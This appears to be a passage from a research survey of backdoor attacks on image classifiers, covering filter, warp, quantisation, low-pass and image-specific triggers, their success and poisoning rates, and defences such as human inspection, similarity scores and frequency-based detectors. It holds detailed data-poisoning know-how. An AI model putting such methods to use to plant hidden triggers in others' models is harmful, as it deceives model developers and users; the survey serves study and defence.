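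The attack worked on all four datasets, with success rates between 99.79% and 99.99%. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded reliably with 6 bits or fewer but was weaker with 7. At 7 bits, the levels are only 2 apart, so rounding changes each value by at most about 1.

Both papers tested whether people could spot the triggered images. In each study, 40 participants learned how the triggers worked and then judged 25 original and 25 altered traffic signs for each attack. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that participants mistook for clean ones. Guessing would give about 50%.

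| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang, Zhai and Ma |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Blend | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Sinusoid | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Reflection | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Warp | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| Quantisation with dithering | – | 50.7 |

The two studies got very similar results for the attacks they both tested. Participants spotted some of the warps because a round sign was slightly out of round or a straight edge was slightly curved. They did no better than chance at spotting quantisation. The participants knew what to look for and the images were small traffic signs, so the results don't show that reflections are easier to spot than patches in general.

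A program can detect quantisation much more easily than a person can. After the transformation, each channel contains at most 32 different values, while a detailed photograph normally contains many more. Wang, Zhai and Ma suggest that checking colour depth could detect the attack. This would work best on losslessly stored images, since resizing or JPEG compression creates intermediate values. These operations might also damage the trigger.

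### Removing fine detail

A low-pass filter removes the finest detail from an image. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, convert each image into its frequency coefficients, set all those outside a chosen radius of the lowest frequency to zero and convert the result back into pixels. FTrojan, the frequency-based attack described earlier, instead changes selected coefficients.

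A smaller radius removes more detail. The maximum for a CIFAR-10 image is 16, and the attack worked well at 12, which removes about half of all coefficients. People barely notice the change because the fine waves contribute little to most photographs. The residual is the missing detail with its sign reversed. It is close to zero in a clear sky and larger around leaves, fur or the edges of objects.

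At a filter radius of 12 or less, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was close to 100% even when Liu, Wang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training set. At larger radii, the filter removes so little that the trigger becomes hard to learn.

### Success rates and control of training

The following table gives the attack success rates in percent. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, which all three papers used with eight classes based on make-up, smiles and open mouths. The ranges for the colour filters cover different network designs.

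| Transformation | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville filter | – | 99.7–100 | 98.7–99.7 | – |
| Gotham filter | – | 100 | 99.3–99.8 | – |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.86 | 99.55 | 98.78 | 99.33 |
| Quantisation (BppAttack) | 99.79 | 99.91 | 99.96 | 99.99 |
| Low-pass filter | 99.78 | 97.10 | 98.27 | 99.62 |

The differences are too small to support a ranking, especially because the researchers used different networks and poisoning rates. The low-pass figures are for the weakest filter that still worked well, so a stronger filter might do better.

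All four papers assume that the attacker controls the training, but the colour filters depend on this least. Liu, Lee and colleagues planted them with poisoned samples, and the TrojAI team planted its triggers by altering training images and their labels. The basic low-pass attack and the basic warp also use altered images with changed labels, so they might work through poisoned data alone. The more precise versions require additional images with correct labels, so an outsider would need access to a larger share of the data.

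The case that an attacker must control training is strongest for quantisation. Wang, Zhai and Ma found that training with the usual loss had difficulty converging on such small changes, and they used a different loss and training procedure. For comparison, they also trained one CIFAR-10 model in the ordinary way, and Neural Cleanse flagged it. This suggests that ordinary training can plant at least some form of this backdoor.

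### When honest photographs carry the trigger

People apply filters to their photographs, cameras produce slightly blurred images, and phones and websites compress nearly every image. If the attacker's transformation resembles one of these changes, many unpoisoned photographs will carry the trigger. The effect depends on whether those photographs are in the training set or only appear after training.

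Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes and the attacker's trigger is a sepia filter. The attacker applies it to 500 images, spread evenly over the nine classes other than "bird", and labels them all "bird". The set also contains 1,000 clean sepia photographs, 100 per class, all correctly labelled. The sepia cat pictures then include about 56 labelled "bird" and 100 labelled "cat". The usual loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these proportions, so a new sepia cat should get a probability of about 36% for "bird" and 64% for "cat". The network predicts "cat", and the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker needs more poisoned images than clean sepia ones in each of the nine classes.

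The TrojAI test team and Nguyen and Tran both used the same effect deliberately, the former by putting polygons on correctly labelled images and the latter with random warps. A developer who adds randomly recoloured, blurred or compressed copies of clean images to the training set might weaken a transformation trigger in the same way, without knowing it exists.

Most photographs on the web have gone through JPEG compression, so compression at a typical quality cannot serve as a trigger. Unusually strong compression might work, but then a clean image that several services have compressed in turn could activate the backdoor.

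If the training set contains no correctly labelled sepia photographs, however, users who later submit some can activate the backdoor by accident. If a service classifies 10,000 photographs a day and 50 of them have the attacker's filter, a backdoor with a 99% success rate would give nearly all 50 the target label. Over a month, that would be about 1,500 identical errors, which could reveal the backdoor. A test set with the same share of filtered photographs would show a drop in accuracy of only half a percentage point, which is easy to overlook. Standard test sets may contain no such photographs, in which case good clean accuracy does not rule out accidental activation.

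Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor trained with one low-pass filter radius also responded to nearby radiuses, with a high success rate. They tested only their own filter, but a photograph that is slightly out of focus or enlarged from a smaller version also lacks fine detail, so it might activate the backdoor. They made the backdoor more precise by adding training images that were filtered at nearby radiuses and labeled correctly. Blurring all incoming images, which weakened the noise triggers described earlier, could also activate a low-pass trigger.

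When Nguyen and Tran designed their warp, they rejected rotations, changes of scale and changes of perspective because ordinary photography produces them too, so a transformed photograph can be identical to a clean photograph of the same scene from another viewpoint. Elastic warps are much rarer. After training with random warps, their networks classified images with other warps correctly almost as often as clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.55% with other warps and 94.15% on clean images, and on CelebA it was 76.74% and 78.99%. Precise triggers are therefore possible, at least when the network has been trained to ignore similar warps.

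*FaceHack* (2020) uses social-media filters as triggers, including ones that make a face look older or younger or add make-up or a smile. It also tests a natural smile, which an attacker can use without editing software, but any smiling person could activate that backdoor by accident.

### False alarms

Harmless filtered photographs also make detection harder. Suppose a defender has a program that recognises sepia images perfectly. In a training set of one million photographs, it flags 10,000 harmless images and 1,000 poisoned ones, so only about 9% of the flagged images are poisoned. The defender has to combine the filter with other evidence, such as incorrect labels or an unusual concentration of filtered images in one class.

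*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a detector that tests a finished model by applying five known Instagram filters to clean images and checking whether the predicted class changes. Some predictions also changed in models without a backdoor. This is expected, since a black-and-white filter removes colour that the model may need. The new labels are more informative than the number of changes, because a backdoor with one target label should send images from many classes to that label, while a simple loss of information should usually produce more varied errors.

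Even consistent errors do not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Liu, Lee and colleagues reconstructed a pattern resembling deer antlers from clean CIFAR-10 models, and in a few models such patterns changed the prediction for up to 80% of the images tested. The models had learned to associate antlers with the label "deer". The researchers also scanned 30 models from a public collection and found a pattern that made one model assign 88.1% of test images to the age group 25 to 32. They could conclude only that this model was suspicious or at least faulty.

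False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI too. Reese and colleagues report that detectors often responded to ordinary classification errors, which participants had to find ways to exclude. The programme also found that models can acquire what it calls natural trojans by learning shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. A filter could become such a shortcut if most of the photographs of one class came from a website that gives all its pictures the same tint. An attacker who noticed this could exploit the tint without altering the training data.

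## Triggers computed separately for each image

An input-dependent trigger is a pattern that the injection function computes anew from the content of each image. If g is the rule that turns an image into a pattern, a visible trigger of this kind has the form

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ g(x)

and a faint one is usually a sum, x′ = x + g(x).

In an invented example, much simpler than the published attacks, the attacker sets the bottom-right pixel of each poisoned image to the average brightness of the rest of the image. That pixel is 120 in a photograph with an average of 120, and 90 in one with an average of 90. The poisoned images share only this relation between the corner and the rest of the image, so the network has to learn it.

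Random placement and fresh noise also vary from image to image, but the attacker chooses them without regard to the image's content. Filters are closer to image-specific triggers because the pixel changes they make depend on the image. However, the network can detect the tint or blur that a filter gives every image without matching a pattern to a particular image.

The boundary between these triggers and fixed ones isn't sharp, because the function g is also a fixed rule once the attacker has built it. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, call an attack sample-specific if no two images receive the same trigger. They exclude ordinary blends, even though the residual (the difference between the poisoned and clean images) varies from image to image, so by "trigger" they must mean the key pattern. A filter has no key pattern, so the definition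 doesn't settle how to classify it.

### Exclusivity

A trigger is exclusive if a pattern made for one image does not work on another. For example, if someone copies the corner pixel with value 120 onto the photograph with an average of 90, the pixel does not match that photograph and the backdoor should stay inactive.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, which they published before their work on warping, set two conditions for a strictly input-dependent attack. Here f is the classifier, yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, and B inserts a pattern into an image:

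- Diversity: ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ > ε‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for some fixed ε above 0
- Non-reusability: f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ whenever i and j are different

Diversity means that different images get noticeably different patterns, and non-reusability is another name for exclusivity. Diversity alone does not ensure exclusivity. The random patches of Salem and colleagues all differed, but any of them could activate the backdoor on any image.

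Exclusivity makes a suspected trigger harder for a defender to confirm. The usual test is to copy the trigger onto clean images and see whether their labels change, but an exclusive trigger leaves most of those labels unchanged.

### A generator trained with the classifier

Nguyen and Tran compute the patterns with a generator, a network that compresses the image into a short description and expands this into a pattern. A second network, which they train beforehand, chooses the mask. They then train the pattern generator and the classifier together, handling each training image in one of three ways:

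- With a probability of 10%, they insert the image's own pattern and use the target label.
- With a probability of 10%, they insert another image's pattern and keep the correct label.
- Otherwise, they leave the image clean and keep the correct label.

Training on images that carry another image's pattern makes the classifier respond to a pattern only on the image it was generated for. Nguyen and Tran also add a term to the loss, ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, where g is the generator and x and x′ are two different clean images. This term is large when the generator produces similar patterns for dissimilar images.

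The table gives their results in percent.

| Dataset | Clean images, correct label | Own pattern, target label | Another image's pattern, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| German traffic signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

The attack worked on test images that neither network had seen during training, so the classifier had learned a general relation between an image and its pattern. A pattern made for one image usually did not activate the backdoor on another. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled about 12% of the images that carried another image's pattern, compared with about 5% of clean images. The pattern may have caused some of these errors by covering part of the object rather than by activating the backdoor.

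Nguyen and Tran also tested the attack without each part of its design. When they trained the classifier without images carrying another image's pattern, it labelled only about 10% of such images correctly in the CIFAR-10 test. About 10% of the test images belong to the target class, so this result suggests that nearly every pattern worked on nearly every image. Trigger inversion also easily detected the backdoor in this version.

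Without the diversity term, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. Adding an image's own pattern then gave the same result as adding another image's pattern, but training required a different label for each case. Training failed, and accuracy stayed at 10%. Removing both the diversity term and this label requirement produced an ordinary patch backdoor.

Salem and colleagues had also trained a generator together with the classifier, but their patches did not depend on the image. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that their own patterns, which do depend on the image, are visible and look unnatural.

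*LIRA*, by Doan, Lao and colleagues, trains a trigger generator and a classifier together to make the trigger pattern invisible. The generator adds a faint pattern to the whole image, x′ = x + g(x), and no pixel value may change by more than ε. Training adjusts both networks so that the classifier gives triggered images the target label, and it also adjusts the classifier to keep labeling clean images correctly.

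If both networks change at every step, training can get stuck. Doan and colleagues therefore update the generator only once per pass through the data. After 50 passes, they train only the classifier.

They set ε to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 1.3 levels out of 255, so in an ordinary image file no value would change by more than one level. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, after rounding, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy was similar to that of unpoisoned networks.

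Doan and colleagues also ran the same kind of traffic-sign test as the warping study. Participants judged 60.8% of the triggered images and 60.0% of the clean images to be clean, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The figures for patches, blends, reflections and warps are identical to those in the warping study, so Doan and colleagues probably reused them.

Unlike Nguyen and Tran's method, the LIRA objective does not include images with swapped patterns. LIRA's patterns can differ between images, but the training does not force each pattern to work only on the image it was computed for.

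### A message hidden in the image

Li and colleagues wanted an attack that requires changing only the training images and their labels. Their method, which later authors call ISSBA, uses ideas from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

1. The attacker trains an encoder and a decoder together on clean images. The encoder takes an image and a short text and returns a similar-looking image, from which the decoder has to recover the text.
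2. The attacker chooses one text, such as the name of the target label, and uses the encoder to hide it in some training images.
3. The attacker gives these images the target label.
4. The victim trains an ordinary classifier, which learns to associate the hidden text with that label.

The encoder's loss penalises visible changes, so the encoder learns to fit the message to each picture, and the residual (the change made to the pixels) differs from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes an older attack that instead hides a hand-designed pattern by overwriting the last binary digit of each pixel value.

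Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 200 classes from ImageNet and on photographs of 100 celebrities. They mainly used a poisoning rate of 10%, but 2% was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Training the encoder on ImageNet took more than seven hours, but an attacker can reuse an existing encoder, since one trained on faces worked about as well on ImageNet.

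Li and colleagues tested exclusivity by adding the residual from one image to another. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that the drop was small for faces because faces resemble one another. They had aligned and cropped the photographs, so a pattern made for one face would fit most others. The face backdoor therefore meets their definition of sample-specific but is not exclusive.

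The backdoor also worked at least 99.9% of the time on images of pure random noise with the text hidden in them. The classifiers had not been trained on such images, so they had probably learned to detect some trace that the encoder leaves in any input. The meaning of the text does not matter. *GhostEncoder* (2023), which adapts the method to image encoders trained without labels, requires only that the hidden information be the same in every poisoned image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) uses the same kind of hidden text to attack models in phone apps.

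### Edges that an autoencoder fades

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, also alter only the data and its labels, but start from a visible pattern. An edge-detection program finds the outlines in a photograph, and the attacker colours them dark red. A bicycle and a dog have different outlines, so the pattern depends on the picture.

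The attacker then passes the image through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn images with red outlines into the clean originals. The autoencoder removes most of the red but leaves some error in the picture, which serves as the trigger. The injection function is x′ = E(I(x)), where I draws the outlines on image x and E is the autoencoder.

The table compares the edge trigger with ISSBA at a poisoning rate of 10%. Both papers used ImageNet subsets and celebrity faces, though not the same images. The last column shows the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from the papers' measures of image quality.

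| Trigger | Images | Attack success | Success with another image's residual | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | ImageNet | 99.5% | 23.3% | 11 levels |
| Hidden text (ISSBA) | Faces | 100% | 98.1% | 9 levels |
| Edges and autoencoder | ImageNet | 99.83% | 0.24% | 16 levels |
| Edges and autoencoder | Faces | 99.98% | 1.52% | 13 levels |

The edge trigger succeeded 94.63% of the time on ImageNet and 99.53% on the faces with only 1% of the training set poisoned. Training the autoencoder took less than three minutes.

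Zhang and colleagues call their trigger imperceptible, but its typical change is about as large as the striped sinusoid's, described earlier. The autoencoder's errors may be harder to see than stripes if they lie mostly in fine detail. ISSBA changes some pixel values by more than 80 levels, and neither trigger is nearly as faint as LIRA's.

The low success rates with another image's residual may not show that the edge trigger is highly exclusive, because some ordinary filters would probably pass the same test. For example, the residual of a low-pass filter records the fine detail removed from one particular photograph. Adding it to a second photograph leaves that photograph sharp, with a faint negative of the first photograph's outlines over it, so a backdoor that responds to missing detail would stay inactive. An autoencoder also tends to lose fine detail, and the classifier may have learned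 to recognise this loss instead of anything about the edges. Passing clean images through the autoencoder without first drawing the outlines would help distinguish these explanations.

(Readers of the paper should know that its introduction confuses two earlier attacks. It describes Nguyen and Tran's triggers as not exclusive and Li and colleagues' generator as not transferable. The section on related work correctly has it the other way round.)

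### Training images that don't contain the trigger

In all of these attacks, the training images and the test images carry the same kind of trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) instead uses one injection function for training images and another for test images. At test time, the attacker pastes an ordinary coloured patch onto the image. The poisoned training images don't contain the patch, and their labels are correct.

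The attack assumes that the victim takes an existing network and retrains its last layer or layers. Suppose the attacker wants a lighter with a patch on it to be classified as a bee. Let t be a photograph of a bee, s̃ a photograph of a lighter with the patch, and f(x) the values that the network computes for an image x just before its last layer. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that solves

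minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with |z − t| < 16 at every pixel

The poisoned image looks like a bee and has the label "bee", but the network's internal values for it resemble those for the lighter with the patch. The last layer receives only these values, so it learns to associate them with "bee". Saha and colleagues computed many poisoned images together, using varied lighters and patch positions, so that the attack would also work on new photographs.

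Each poisoned image gets its own faint change, but the trigger at test time is a fixed patch, so the attack is input-dependent only during training. An attacker could also print the patch and stick it on an object, which is not practical with the faint patterns.

Saha and colleagues first trained networks to distinguish two ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. Across ten pairs of classes, the networks correctly classified an average of 98.2% of clean images but only 43.7% of images with the patch. With two classes, every misclassified image gets the target label, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time. With 400 poisoned images, the success rate rose to about 79%, nearly the same as for visible patches with changed labels. The patch covered less than 2% of the image.

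The attack was weaker in harder settings. In networks with 20 classes, it succeeded 69.3% of the time on images from one chosen class, but 30.7% of the time when the images could come from any class other than the target. With 1,000 classes, the success rate was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000 poisoned images.

Retraining more of the network also helps the victim, because it changes the internal values that the attacker tried to match. In a two-class test, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35% when the victim retrained three layers. The attacker doesn't need to control the training but must know which existing network the victim will use. The attacker could plausibly know this when many developers start from the same few public models.

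### A faint pattern for every class

Most attacks have one target label. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 faint patterns for ImageNet, one for each class, so the attacker can choose any label at test time, which is why they call the attack universal. A network computes the patterns, but each pattern is the same for every image, so these are additive triggers rather than input-dependent ones.

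The main difficulty is that poisoning 1,000 classes separately would require very many images. Lin and colleagues therefore describe each class by its typical internal values in a public, already trained network, and link similar classes in a graph. A graph convolutional network, which passes information between linked items, then computes all the trigger patterns together. Its loss penalises patterns that are too visible and patterns that don't make the public network return the intended label.

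The table compares the attack success rates, averaged over all classes, with those of Univ, an earlier attack that uses visible patterns.

| Poisoned images per class | Poisoning rate | Univ | IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.3% for poisoning rates "as low as 0.16%", but the detailed results show 72.0% at that rate. This is still very high for two images per class, and the poisoning may not explain all of it. Lin and colleagues optimise the patterns to mislead an unpoisoned network, so each pattern is also a universal adversarial perturbation and might mislead a similar network that has no backdoor. Testing the patterns on an unpoisoned copy of the victim's network would show how much the poisoning adds.

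The results on other networks fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues computed the patterns with a ResNet-18. At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 79.35% of the time on the related ResNet-50 but only 5.10% of the time on a vision transformer, which has a different design. However, success on the transformer rose to 75.37% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, so the poisoned images do affect it.

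### How realistic the threat is

Researchers disagree about whether input-dependent triggers are a practical danger. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) argue in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* that fixed patterns are more realistic because input-dependent ones have extra requirements, such as access to the training algorithm. In 2020, Li and colleagues made a similar objection to Nguyen and Tran's attack when they presented ISSBA as an alternative that does not need this access.

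The argument holds for Nguyen and Tran's attack and for LIRA, which both train the generator and the classifier together, but not for input-dependent triggers in general. ISSBA and the edge trigger need only altered images and labels, and their success rates were close to 100%.

Control of training is also more common than the argument implies, because anyone who publishes a model for others to download has it. Aseervatham and colleagues themselves say that input-dependent triggers suit attacks on people who use such models.

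Fixed patterns are simpler to use. Anyone who can edit a picture can stamp a square on it, and Aseervatham and colleagues point out that even people with little technical knowledge could carry out such an attack. For ISSBA and the edge trigger, the attacker needs a suitable network and has to run every test image through it, which is hard to do when the images come straight from a camera.

Both methods also change the labels, and faint triggers may not work well without this. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) poisoned a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and kept the labels correct. Faint colour-quantisation triggers had success rates of only about 1%, compared with 37% for a patch. Those triggers are not input-dependent, so this evidence is indirect.

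Someone who collects training data from strangers is probably more likely to encounter a fixed trigger pattern than one computed for each image, but ISSBA shows that the latter is also possible.

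## Finding poisoned images from the pixels alone

Someone who collects training data from strangers can check it before training a model, when only the images and their labels are available. Whether a trigger is invisible at this stage depends on who is looking and how. A person might miss a change in a single photograph but see it at once beside the original, and a program might measure a change that people can't see even in a side-by-side comparison. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that papers on attacks often claim or assume that people won't notice the altered images, but rarely test this.

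### What people notice

In dirty-label poisoning, the wrong label can reveal a poisoned image even if its trigger is too faint to see. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much this helps. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. They then recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and assigned three people to each set. These inspectors saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

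| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | more than 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. Someone who flags 9% of images at random would miss 91% of the poisoned ones, so people did only slightly better than chance when the labels were correct. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so results on larger photographs may differ.

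Liu, Li and colleagues asked computer science students to judge images without their labels. They collected 30,369 judgements on ten backdoor attacks and ten kinds of adversarial example, using images from six datasets. One questionnaire showed each altered image beside its original, a second showed three clean images from the same dataset as a guide, and a third showed no clean examples. The table gives the percentage of images that participants called altered or suspicious.

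| Images | Beside the original | With three clean examples | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, average | 75.9 | 62.2 | 67.9 |
| Square patch computed from a network | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| Nashville colour filter | 98.6 | 33–39 | 33–39 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 28.5 | 17.8 | 32.6 |
| Clean images | 5.2 | 12.5 | 23.7 |

Participants easily spotted patches under all conditions, except for very small ones on large images. Nearly everybody noticed the colour filter when they saw it beside the original, but only about a third of the judgements were correct without the original, presumably because a filtered photograph looks like many ordinary ones. Without examples, participants could barely tell warped images from clean ones. They called 32.6% of the warped images suspicious, but also 23.7% of the clean ones.

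Liu, Li and colleagues expected people without clean examples to do worst, and they take the higher average in the last column as evidence against this. But detection rose by only 6 percentage points between the last two columns, while false alarms rose by 11, so the participants had probably become more suspicious of all the images without getting better at telling poisoned ones from clean ones.

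Knowing what to look for seems to help more. In the warping study described earlier, Nguyen and Tran explained the trigger to their participants, who caught 61% of the warped traffic signs, about twice the students' highest rate. Overall, 28% of their answers were wrong, which means they also called about 17% of the clean signs altered. The two studies used different images, so explaining the trigger may not account for the whole difference. A defender usually doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, so the students' results are probably closer to what an ordinary inspection would find.

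Liu, Li and colleagues found that triggers were easier to see on plain backgrounds, such as a blue sky or a white wall, than in detailed photographs.

The two larger studies got different results for clean-label poisoning, but they can both be right because they tested different attacks. Zeng, Pan and colleagues' inspectors missed most of it, while Liu, Li and colleagues call the clean-label triggers they tested highly detectable. The tasks differed too, since the students looked only for anything unnatural, while the professionals also had to check the labels.

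A more recent test supports the more pessimistic view. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people learned about typical triggers and tried to pick out one poisoned image from each group of five, but did no better than guessing. The same paper proposes the attack, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Inspection is also slow. The students needed a median of 66 seconds for 20 images when they had three clean examples. At that speed, a million images would take more than 900 hours. Cheaper labour may not solve this. When Liu, Li and colleagues tried the side-by-side test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, workers marked about half of the pairs as different, whether the images were identical or completely different.

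### What similarity scores measure

Instead of asking people, a researcher can compute how similar the poisoned image is to the original. The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes in pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts this into decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means that the images are more alike. If an attacker makes one pixel of a 10 by 10 greyscale image brighter by 100, the MSE is 100² / 100 = 100, and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(650.25), or about 28.1 decibels. Making every pixel brighter by 10 gives the same MSE and PSNR. The first change is a bright dot that anyone would notice on a plain background, while the second looks like a slightly longer exposure.

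The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to be closer to human vision. It compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in one image and the same window y in the other, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If a window's average brightness is 100 and every pixel becomes 10 brighter, the variance and covariance don't change, and the score is about 2 × 100 × 110 / (100² + 110²) = 0.995. A bright dot in an evenly coloured window adds variance where there was none, so the score for that window drops sharply. But if the image is large, most windows don't contain the dot, and the image's average score stays high.

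A third measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), feeds both images to a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. This network is trained on other data and is not the model under attack. Identical images score 0.

Liu, Li and colleagues checked how well these measures predict what people notice. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. A high PSNR or SSIM should mean a low detection rate, so if either is a good predictor, its correlation with the detection rate should be close to −1.

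| Measure | Beside the original | With three clean examples | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

All three measures work fairly well for side-by-side comparisons, as expected, since they also compare an image with its original. They are much worse at predicting whether an altered image will look normal to someone who sees it alone. The Nashville filter had the lowest PSNR of all the attacks, 12.6 decibels, but most people accepted the filtered photographs when they couldn't see the originals. The BadNets patch had an SSIM of 0.953, yet participants noticed local patches about 90% of the time on average.

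The scores are more useful for comparing triggers of the same type. Among attacks that add faint noise to the whole image, the correlation between PSNR and detection was −0.80 with clean examples and −0.75 without them.

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a program will miss the trigger either. Colour quantisation, for example, fooled people but is easy for a program to detect. Defenders can rarely use these scores, because they don't have the original image for comparison.

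### Distance from the average image

A defender who doesn't have the original can still check whether an image is unusual compared with the rest of the dataset. Chen and colleagues' outlier test did this by discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average, but it missed all those with faint glasses.

The test also missed all the noisy copies of a single face, but that is weak evidence. The copies are almost exactly as far from the average as the original photograph, and a randomly chosen photograph has a 95% chance of falling outside the furthest 5%. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the cartoon, the noise pattern or the opaque glasses. They also considered looking for people with unusually many photographs, since poisoning adds images to the target class. This didn't work because the number of photographs per person already varied widely in the clean data.

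Zeng, Pan and colleagues used distance for the opposite purpose, to find images that are probably clean. From each CIFAR-10 class, they selected the 100 images closest to the class average. When a third of a class carried the BadNets trigger, 63 of the selected images were clean, compared with an expected 67 by chance. On a clean-label backdoor, the method did exactly as well as chance. It helped somewhat with flipped labels, where 92 of the selected images were correctly labeled, compared with 83 by chance.

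This kind of distance adds up differences over the whole image, and differences between scenes are usually much larger than the change a trigger makes. A better test would measure a property that a trigger alters but that mostly stays the same from scene to scene.

### Why triggers show up in fine detail

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, looked for such a property in the images' frequency coefficients, which they computed with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). For a row of N pixels with values g(0) to g(N − 1), the coefficient of wave number k is

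D(k) = w(k) Σ g(x) cos[π(x + ½)k / N]

The sum runs over all pixels in the row. The factor w(k) is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. The coefficient for k = 0 measures overall brightness, and larger values of k correspond to finer waves. For a whole image, the transform is applied to the rows and then to the columns.

The following table shows the coefficients for a row of four pixels that gets gradually brighter, and for the same row with one pixel turned white.

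| Pixel values | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 230.0 | −22.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| 100, 110, 255, 130 | 297.5 | −58.8 | −67.5 | 86.6 |

Two broad waves describe the first row almost completely. The white pixel changes every coefficient and makes the finest wave, which was almost absent, one of the strongest.

Most of a photograph resembles the first row, because colours usually change gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture. Zeng, Park and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the average strength of the waves falls roughly with the square of their frequency, so a wave with twice the frequency is about a quarter as strong.

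The DCT is linear, so the coefficients of a poisoned image are those of the clean image plus those of the residual. A small patch has sharp edges, which contain many frequencies, including very high ones. The photograph's own low-frequency coefficients are large enough to hide the patch's, but the patch stands out at high frequencies.

Blending is less straightforward. Zeng, Park and colleagues explain its traces by the fact that the two pictures are unrelated, so the outlines of one run across smooth areas of the other and neighbouring pixels differ more. But blending also fades the photograph's own detail. Let Eₓ and Eₖ be the average squared coefficients of the photograph and the key pattern at some high frequency. If the two pictures are unrelated, the blend has an average of

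(1 − α)²Eₓ + α²Eₖ

At a blend ratio of 0.2, this is 0.64Eₓ + 0.04Eₖ, which exceeds Eₓ only if Eₖ is more than nine times Eₓ. A noise pattern or a cartoon with hard outlines may well have that much more fine detail than a photograph, but a second photograph usually won't. If the attacker adds the faint picture without dimming the original, the average is Eₓ + α²Eₖ, which is higher than Eₓ for any key.

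### A detector trained on random manipulations

Zeng, Park and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise these traces. They took clean images and made an altered copy of each one using one of five random manipulations:

- a white rectangle
- a rectangle of a random colour
- Gaussian noise
- a shadow of random shape
- a faint blend with another image from the dataset

The network learned to tell clean images from altered ones using only their DCT coefficients. The researchers tested it on triggers not in its training data and compared it with a network trained on pixel values. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that each network detected. The last row is calculated from the reported accuracies, using the fact that half of the test images were clean.

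| Trigger | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, DCT | German traffic signs, DCT | Faces, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 1.38 | 90.50 | 92.55 | 96.94 |
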